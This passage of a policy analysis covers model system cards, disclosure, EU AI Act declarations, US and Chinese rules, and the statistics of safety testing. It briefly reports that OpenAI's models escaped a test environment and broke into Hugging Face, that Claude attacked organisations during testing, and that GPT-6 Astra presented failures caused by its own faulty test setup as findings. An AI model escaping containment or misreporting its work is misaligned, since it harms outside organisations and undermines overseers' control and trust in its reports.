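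Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical review of the card for Anthropic's next release, calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology and thinks that the method usually gives good results, but disagrees with Anthropic about AI research. In the September card, Anthropic gave a low rating partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the two figures measure the same thing, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled, and a numerical threshold helps only when the quantity can be measured well enough to compare with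 it.

### Corrections and changing tests

System cards change after publication, and their change logs are among the few direct signs of how accurate they are. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic corrected errors in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after releasing it in June, including charts that named the wrong model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had included a quotation from a different model and an outdated account of an outside evaluator's findings, and Anthropic fixed both the next day.

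Most of these errors were small, and the companies deserve credit for listing them. Their corrections still fall short of the FactSheets rule. OpenAI's card shows the new HealthBench scores without the old ones, so readers cannot tell how large the mistake was. OpenAI also removed a chart from another section to reduce confusion. Under the FactSheets rule, it would have had to keep the chart and add an explanation.

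Developers also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models score too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. These are good reasons, but each retirement ends a series of scores that customers could have used to compare models. OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

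How a developer reports a score can also change the ranking. Longer answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Astra ranks first among the five OpenAI models compared, with an adjusted score of 58.3, but third without the adjustment, with 56.9. The adjustment seems reasonable, and OpenAI publishes both figures. A supplier that published only the more favorable figure could still truthfully say it had reported its result.

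### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator specifies a piece of information and what would count as adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their main models, scored the reports, and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled public information for the other six.

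The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They tended to publish many evaluations but few details of the methods, often too few for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so buyers could not tell how much of a high test score came from memorization.

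The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the index's indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

Effort also affects the scores, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better and the three lowest scorers did not write one. The index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn a point for an incorrect statement. The results are already dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they are based on, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both much older than the models in the September cards.

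*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares ethical guidelines for AI with documentation frameworks and with actual model cards. Almost all the cards recommended as good examples discuss bias and performance limits, but they lack comprehensive risk assessments. Only one model's card reports on audits. Neither the cards nor the frameworks cover certification or regular checks that a model complies with laws or specifications. These last two gaps are probably the most important for anyone hoping to use model cards as declarations, because certification and compliance checks link a model's results to requirements.

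Some gaps in documentation come from the formats themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, finds that model cards and FactSheets require only limited information about how a test is scored, including the graders, their instructions and the cut-offs. Yet Riegler and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4 changed greatly depending on the grader. The paper proposes *fairness cards*, which would document the evaluation instead of the model and require these details and the randomness settings.

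Other researchers have proposed reporting standards for particular needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites two from 2025: STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, and Audit Cards, which add context to evaluation results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a layer that would organise evaluation results, but only those that developers and others have already published. It is designed to leave open whether a score is adequate for safety or for a regulator, since that depends on the jurisdiction and the use.

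### Reasons for leaving things out

Suppliers have some good reasons not to publish everything, including the need to protect trade secrets. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rival could learn a lot from these details.

Most claims about a model's behaviour can be checked without knowing its architecture, just as a buyer can check a charger's radio noise without its circuit diagram. Training data is a harder case because it can reveal whether the model had seen the test questions, but a developer could measure the overlap and publish the result without publishing the data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the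 companies with the most advanced models, which probably have more to lose from disclosure.

Disclosure could also enable misuse. A full account of a successful jailbreak would help other people repeat it, and the transcripts of a biological weapons exercise could be dangerous. This is a strong reason to withhold prompts and answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold sample sizes, error margins and overall rates. For example, Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the virology test, which would be of little use to a terrorist.

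Publishing a test also makes it easier to game, because the questions can end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI dealt with a version of this problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. A supplier can also keep its questions secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them. An assessor who later sees the file can then confirm that the supplier did not swap the questions after seeing the results. But the fingerprint does not show that the questions were good, so somebody outside the company still has to read them.

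This leads to tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller group gets the details, much as with the supporting file for an ordinary declaration. The EU's Model Documentation Form also separates information for authorities from information for companies that build on the model. The published version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

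Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The organisation, which tracks how 13 developers document the effects of their models, argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible. Tiered disclosure does seem the best way to handle dangerous material, but most customers are in the public tier. A withheld test result is useful to them only if they know who has read it and what that reader concluded.

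## What the law requires model suppliers to declare

The EU's AI Act requires a signed declaration of conformity for *high-risk AI systems*, but not for general-purpose models. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The supplier of a CV sorter will have to sign a statement that the sorter meets the law. If the sorter runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company must document the model, share parts of the documentation and publish a summary of the training data.

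### The declaration for a high-risk system

*Article 47*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the Act, requires the provider (the Act's word for the supplier) to draw up a signed declaration for each high-risk system. The provider must keep the declaration for 10 years after the system goes on the market and give national authorities a copy if they ask. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance.

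The required contents are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*. The entries below are for an invented CV sorter.

| Item in Annex V | Entry for the CV sorter |
|---|---|
| Name, type and any other reference needed to trace the system | CV sorter HS-3, version 3.2 |
| Name and address of the provider or its representative | Example Hiring GmbH, with a street address in Munich |
| Statement of sole responsibility | A sentence stating that the provider alone is responsible for issuing the declaration |
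| Statement of conformity | The system conforms to the AI Act |
| Data protection statement, if the system processes personal data | The system complies with EU data protection law |
| Harmonised standards or common specifications used | A list of standards |
| Outside assessment body, procedure and certificate, where applicable | None, because the company assessed the system itself |
| Place, date, signature, and the signatory's name, function and principal | Munich, with the signature of the head of compliance on behalf of Example Hiring |

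Most of this resembles the ISO/IEC list, but the supplier has much less control over the requirement. Example Models could write Specification 7 for version V and make it as easy to meet as it liked, but Example Hiring has to declare that its system meets the Act's own requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Some of these requirements are still vague, such as the one for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define with a number.

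Annex V has no item for limits on validity. A supplier could presumably add a limit, but not a very wide one, because the supplier has to declare that the system as a whole complies.

These declarations are not yet required. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before most of them were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

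According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 47 is in section 5, so its original application date of August 2, 2026 seems to stand. This probably makes little difference, because the provider has to declare conformity with section 2, which does not apply yet.

The Act sensibly requires the declaration for systems, because a system such as a CV sorter has a definite purpose, unlike a general-purpose model. But this does not explain why model suppliers should not have to declare something that matters across most uses, such as a limit on compliance with harmful requests.

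### What goes into the file on a model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk* and adds further duties. The higher threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

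The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, gives every supplier of a general-purpose model four duties:

- write technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and provide it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or national authorities on request
- give downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model, enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves
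- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A supplier that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and public summary are still compulsory.

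Two annexes to the EU AI Act set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the information required for authorities, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has a shorter list for downstream providers, focused on what they need to build with the model.

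Article 53 mentions evaluation results, but Annex XI details them only for models with systemic risk. The Model Documentation Form, the practical tool for ordinary models, has the same gap. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that outside experts drafted for the Commission. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani present the form as a simple way to put the required information in one place. Each item on the form has boxes showing who should receive it.

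| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | Yes | No | No |
| Range containing the number of parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
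| Main training steps and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Model suppliers should give downstream providers the information meant for them without being asked, and should answer any necessary further question within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Authorities receive information only on request. The AI Office must give a legal basis and purpose for each request, and can ask only for items that are strictly necessary at that time. The form is not published automatically, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

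The form is useful for building products, but it would be a poor basis for a declaration. It has a version number and a date but no statement of conformity and no field for test results. Example Models could complete it for version V without mentioning phishing. The recommended answers are also short, at 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

Oddly, downstream providers do not get the digital fingerprint, though they are the most likely to need to know whether the model they are using is the one the supplier documented. For an online service, suppliers can give its web address on the form as evidence of authenticity, but the address would not show whether the supplier had changed the model behind it.

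### The Model Report

Article 55, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Under Annex XI, they must describe in detail their evaluations, including the results, criteria and metrics, and how they looked for the model's limitations.

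The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these duties into two main documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Safety and Security Framework* sets out how the company will assess and control risks across its models. It has to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

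Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a *Model Report* that describes how it applied the framework to that model. The report covers the risks the company identified, how it analysed and reduced them, how the model behaves, and what outside evaluators found. The company can release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

This report is probably EU law's closest equivalent to a declaration about a general-purpose model. In it, the company identifies a model, applies a stated requirement, gives its evidence and reaches a conclusion. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's threshold for novel weapons is the kind of conclusion that belongs in it.

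The main weakness is that the company both writes and applies the criteria. The Code limits this freedom by requiring safety margins that allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities and for safeguards that users might get around. These are the right concerns, but the Code does not specify how large the margins should be.

Customers also see much less of the Model Report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to reduce risks, and they need not publish them for models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. If version V had systemic risk, Example Models might include its phishing test in the report, with the sample and scoring rule. A bank deciding whether to use V might learn only that the company had found the risk acceptable.

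### What signing the Code does

A supplier that signs the Code promises to follow it. Article 53 lets suppliers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, and Article 55 has a similar rule for models with systemic risk. A supplier that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

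Following a harmonised standard has a stronger effect because it gives the supplier a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must presume that the supplier complies with the duties the standard covers, but they can still show otherwise. EN 18286, a European standard for quality management, does not provide this presumption for models because it concerns high-risk systems.

The Code provides no such presumption. According to its transparency chapter, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signing is weaker evidence than adherence, since a company can sign and then fail to do what it promised. If Example Models advertised version V as "EU compliant" because it had signed the Code, customers should give that claim little weight.

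A company that signs the code of practice has an agreed list of documents and measures to discuss with the AI Office, whereas a company that uses its own method has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. That could be a strong reason for a small supplier with few lawyers to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Suppliers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and suppliers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

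The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can demand information, test a model, require changes to reduce risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The first formal requests for information went out on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model suppliers. That date is consistent with a statement the same week by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the Commission had just used its powers for the first time (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By August 26 a spokesman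 had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

The Commission's questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and it did not name the companies. It also asked suppliers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information required. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a violation, but it does mean that someone outside the company may read the supplier's documentation.

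In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies about such incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

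*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or January. In early December the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These cases may show how much of a model's development the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exclusion applies, a company could have complete documentation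 for every model it sells while its most dangerous model, which it has not released, remains largely outside the Act.

### Checking the supplier's account

Information requests are limited because the supplier writes the answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on suppliers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Computing power is particularly important because it helps determine which models count as having systemic risk.

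*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for how the European Commission can evaluate a model and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on August 10, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can demand much more access to a model than customers get. This may include the parameters, the source code, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the supplier gives its own employees. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The supplier must not impose technical limits that would seriously obstruct the evaluation.

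Outside testers checking the claim about version V through the online service alone would see the combined effect of the model and its filters. With employee-level access, they could switch the filters off, repeat the company's test and find out which of the two caused the refusals. They could also check the fingerprint of the parameters against the one in the declaration.

The Commission may require the supplier to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The supplier could otherwise learn the test prompts and train the model to handle them, though turning off the logs can also make a strange result harder to explain.

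The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the supplier or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but could be awkward to apply, because few organisations have much experience of testing the most advanced models, and those that do often got it by working with the developers. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

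The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make an initial finding of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In ordinary proceedings, a supplier has at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incorrect or misleading information.

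These powers are strong and in principle address much of the open letter's complaint. Their effect depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and computing resources to use them, and on how often it does.

### Publication laws in California and New York

The main American state laws on advanced models require suppliers to publish documents, not to declare conformity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

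Those larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. When the companies release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments, and describes how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

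SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules give a published promise some of the force of a declaration. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or a minimum test score.

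New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

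Companies can withhold some material, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. In California they must describe what kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it. This is better than omitting it silently, but readers still cannot check whether the missing results support the summary.

### The White House Accord and federal proposals

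At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

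The auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards, so at first they may have to audit companies against the companies' own rules. As with other checks on process, passing would show little about how a company's model behaves.

Congress may eventually go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

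### A test threshold in China

China comes closer than the EU or the United States to requiring a declaration about how a model behaves. Under its 2023 rules, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, gave numerical criteria for the assessment. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

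Under the 2024 document, a company had to build a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a random sample of them. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, the document also limited refusals to 5% for a bank of questions that the model should answer. If the company carried out the assessment itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, had to sign the report.

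This has most of the parts of a supplier's declaration, including a stated threshold, a test and signatures. The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea. Example Models left it out of Specification 7, so a model that refused every request would pass.

The content of the Chinese requirement is much harder to recommend. The questions a model is supposed to refuse include political ones, so a high score partly measures censorship. The company also writes its own question bank, within rules on size and coverage, and can make the questions easy for the model to recognise.

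## What test results can establish about capabilities and safety

Suppose Example Models picks 300 phishing requests at random from set T and sends each one to version V once, under conditions C, and V refuses them all. The company can claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that V complies with at most 1% of the requests in T, which is what Specification 7 requires. The claim depends on assumptions about how the company chose the requests and graded the answers, and for a real model most of those assumptions are at least partly false.

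### What 300 refusals show

If V complies with a share *p* of the requests in T, it refuses *n* requests drawn independently at random from T with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model right at the 1% limit would therefore refuse all of 300 such requests only about 4.9% of the time, and one that complies with 2% of requests would do so about 0.2% of the time.

The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance. For *n* trials, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*. For 300 trials, the exact formula gives 0.99%. The 95% describes how often the method gives a limit at least as high as the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular model conforms, which also depends on what the company knew about V beforehand.

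Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. To support a claim that V complies with fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A person reading one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours to check them. In practice the company would use an automated grader, whose mistakes would probably be more common than the failures it was meant to detect.

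A few harmful answers do not sink the 1% claim, but they increase the number of trials it needs.

| Harmful answers | Requests tested | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Does the test support the 1% claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% | No |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0.99% | Yes, just |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 2.3% | No |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.05% | No, just misses |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.85% | Yes |

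A system card that gave only the observed rate of 0.5% would leave readers unable to tell the last three rows apart.

Good models can also fail small tests. If V's true rate were 0.5%, half the limit, V would have only a 22% chance of refusing all 300 requests. A company that expects a few failures should plan a larger test from the start.

The same reasoning applies to capability scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its success rate on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 might be no better.

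### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company's staff wrote only 30 basic requests and reworded each one in ten ways. If V responds the same way to all ten versions of a request, the company effectively has 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% rather than 0.99%. The correct limit would probably be between these two figures, depending on how much the wording matters. Sending one prompt ten times has a similar problem, since it measures the randomness in V's answers to that prompt and reveals little about other prompts.

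Independence also matters when estimating what an attacker can achieve. The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 1% each (1 − 0.99^100) assumes that the attempts are independent. If V always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest, repeating a refused request never works, although trying 100 different random requests still gives a 63% chance. Real fraudsters are likely to do better than 63%, because they can change their wording after each refusal and keep what works.

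If the company wanted to limit someone with 100 independent attempts to a 1% chance of success, V's rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 trials with no successes. Supporting a claim of "1% per determined user" therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much testing as "1% per attempt", and a supplier could easily hide the difference by leaving out the unit.

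### Samples that do not represent the whole

Nobody has a list of all possible phishing requests from which to draw a random sample. The company has to build a bank of requests by asking its staff to write them or by collecting them from the logs of earlier models, and both methods miss some. Suppose that 2% of T consists of requests disguised in a way that nobody on the staff thought of, and that V complies with all of them. V's true rate is then at least 2%, but the company could test 300,000 ordinary requests without discovering this. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to kinds of requests missing from the bank.

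Logs of real requests are probably the best source, though they record how people used an older model, and fraudsters change their methods. The statistics can only support a claim about the bank that the company sampled. The company should judge separately whether the bank resembles T, and defend that judgement in its supporting file.

Grading errors affect the limit in the same way. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, a run of 300 with no harmful answers found supports a limit of 1.24%, which is no longer low enough. ISED warns that an AI model used to count refusals can misclassify answers systematically, and recommends that people check some of the answers. Riegler and colleagues compared graders of Claude Sonnet 4 and found differences far larger than the one-in-five error assumed here, so grading could easily matter more than sample size.

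### Weak elicitation

The main worry about a claim that a model lacks an ability is that the testers did not bring the ability out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an example by accident when it gave leading models some of its own staff's work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too small a token budget, which limits how much a model can write. In 22% of the runs, they could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

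Human testers can make the same mistake. A reader could not detect it from a table of scores and would have to see the settings or the transcripts.

Safeguards can also lower a test score. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on the first try on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, after Anthropic re-released the model with a new cybersecurity classifier. That was about 10 points below its score in June. The classifier flagged more harmless coding requests and passed blocked ones to an older model, Opus 4.8. The lower score is the relevant one for a customer choosing a coding tool, but it would be a poor basis for declaring that Fable 5 lacks some dangerous skill, since part of the drop comes from a filter that somebody might bypass or switch off.

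Testers can also overdo elicitation by adjusting their prompts until they suit the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, addresses this problem in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends using two to five questions for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It lists failure to keep these sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

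Holding requests back for the final test leaves fewer for other uses. If Example Models has a bank of 1,000 requests and holds back 30%, it has 300 for the final test, just enough for a run with no failures to support the 1% claim. If it holds back 20%, the lowest upper limit it can support is 1.5%.

### Questions seen in training

If a model's training data included the test questions, its answers may be memorized. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this *contamination* happens. Developers collect training text from the web, which may include the test files or discussions and worked solutions based on them. The questions and answers used in later training may include close copies of test questions. Some developers deliberately include test questions to raise their leaderboard ranking. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

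Restricting access to a test gives only limited protection against contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, and even restricted tests can leak into training indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's outputs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a single month and now affects base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned.

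Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 chemistry questions correctly, or 70%, but had memorised the answers to 100 of them. It then got only 250 of the other 400 right, or 62.5%. A supplier that had promised at least 70% on these 500 questions would still have told the truth, but the model would probably score lower on a customer's new chemistry questions of similar difficulty.

The direction of the error from contamination depends on the claim. If the supplier wants to show that a model lacks dangerous chemistry knowledge, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. In a refusal test, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. If V learned during training to refuse the requests in the bank, it could refuse all 300 and still comply with new ones.

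ISED recommends keeping part of each test private and comparing the model's scores on the two parts. A much better score on the public part would suggest contamination, provided the parts are equally difficult, and the private part would still give one uncontaminated measurement. The private share has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. Example Models can keep its request bank out of its training data because it controls both, but an outsider has only the company's word that it did so.

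### Reporting the best of several results

Suppose V's true rate of harmful answers is exactly 1% and Example Models runs its test of 300 requests ten times, with fresh requests each time. Each test has a 4.9% chance of finding no harmful answers, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will find none. If the company publishes only that test, its claim of 95% confidence will be false even though the numbers it reports are correct. If it pooled all ten tests, it would probably find about 30 harmful answers in 3,000 requests, which does not support the claim.

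The company might not intend to deceive anyone. It could find a fault in the first test's grader, fix it and start again, then decide that some of the requests in the second test did not belong in T. Each decision can be sensible, but if the company looks for faults only after a bad result, the effect is much the same as picking the best of several tests.

NAAIMES recommends recording which settings the testers tried, which they discarded and why. It also describes *preregistration*, in which researchers agree on their objectives and methods before they collect data, as best practice for AI evaluations. A preregistered plan could list the faults that would justify repeating a test, so Example Models could repeat one for a good reason without making readers suspicious.

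A supplier can legitimately count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as long as it says so. A model that has an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would solve about 94% of them within four attempts. Evaluators call the 50% score pass@1 and the 94% score pass@4. Pass@1 is more relevant to a customer who will use the first answer, while pass@4 is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker may need only one success.

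Comparisons leave even more room for choice. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive tasks. According to the software company MindStudio, this result used an adapter, while the older models in the launch chart were tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio does not consider the adapter unfair in itself, which seems right, because products such as ChatGPT may normally keep a model's reasoning from one step to the next in the same way. Astra's score is still valid under the stated conditions, but its lead over the older models is partly due to differences in how they were tested.

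### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark's name often suggests a broader ability than its questions test. "AGI" in ARC-AGI-3 stands for artificial general intelligence, but the ARC Prize team has cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, according to MindStudio. The team described Astra's result as a step change specifically in interactive reasoning. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for the match between what a test measures and what people take it to measure.

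Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra did better in mathematics, however, and Fable did better in software engineering.

Epoch's staff graded the output on the work tasks against the standard they would expect from an employee. Each task has a list of criteria, and a model must meet all of them before Epoch would hand the task over. In October, the leading models, Astra and Fable 5.1, each met an average of 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so 65% does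 not mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. The exercise originally included a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

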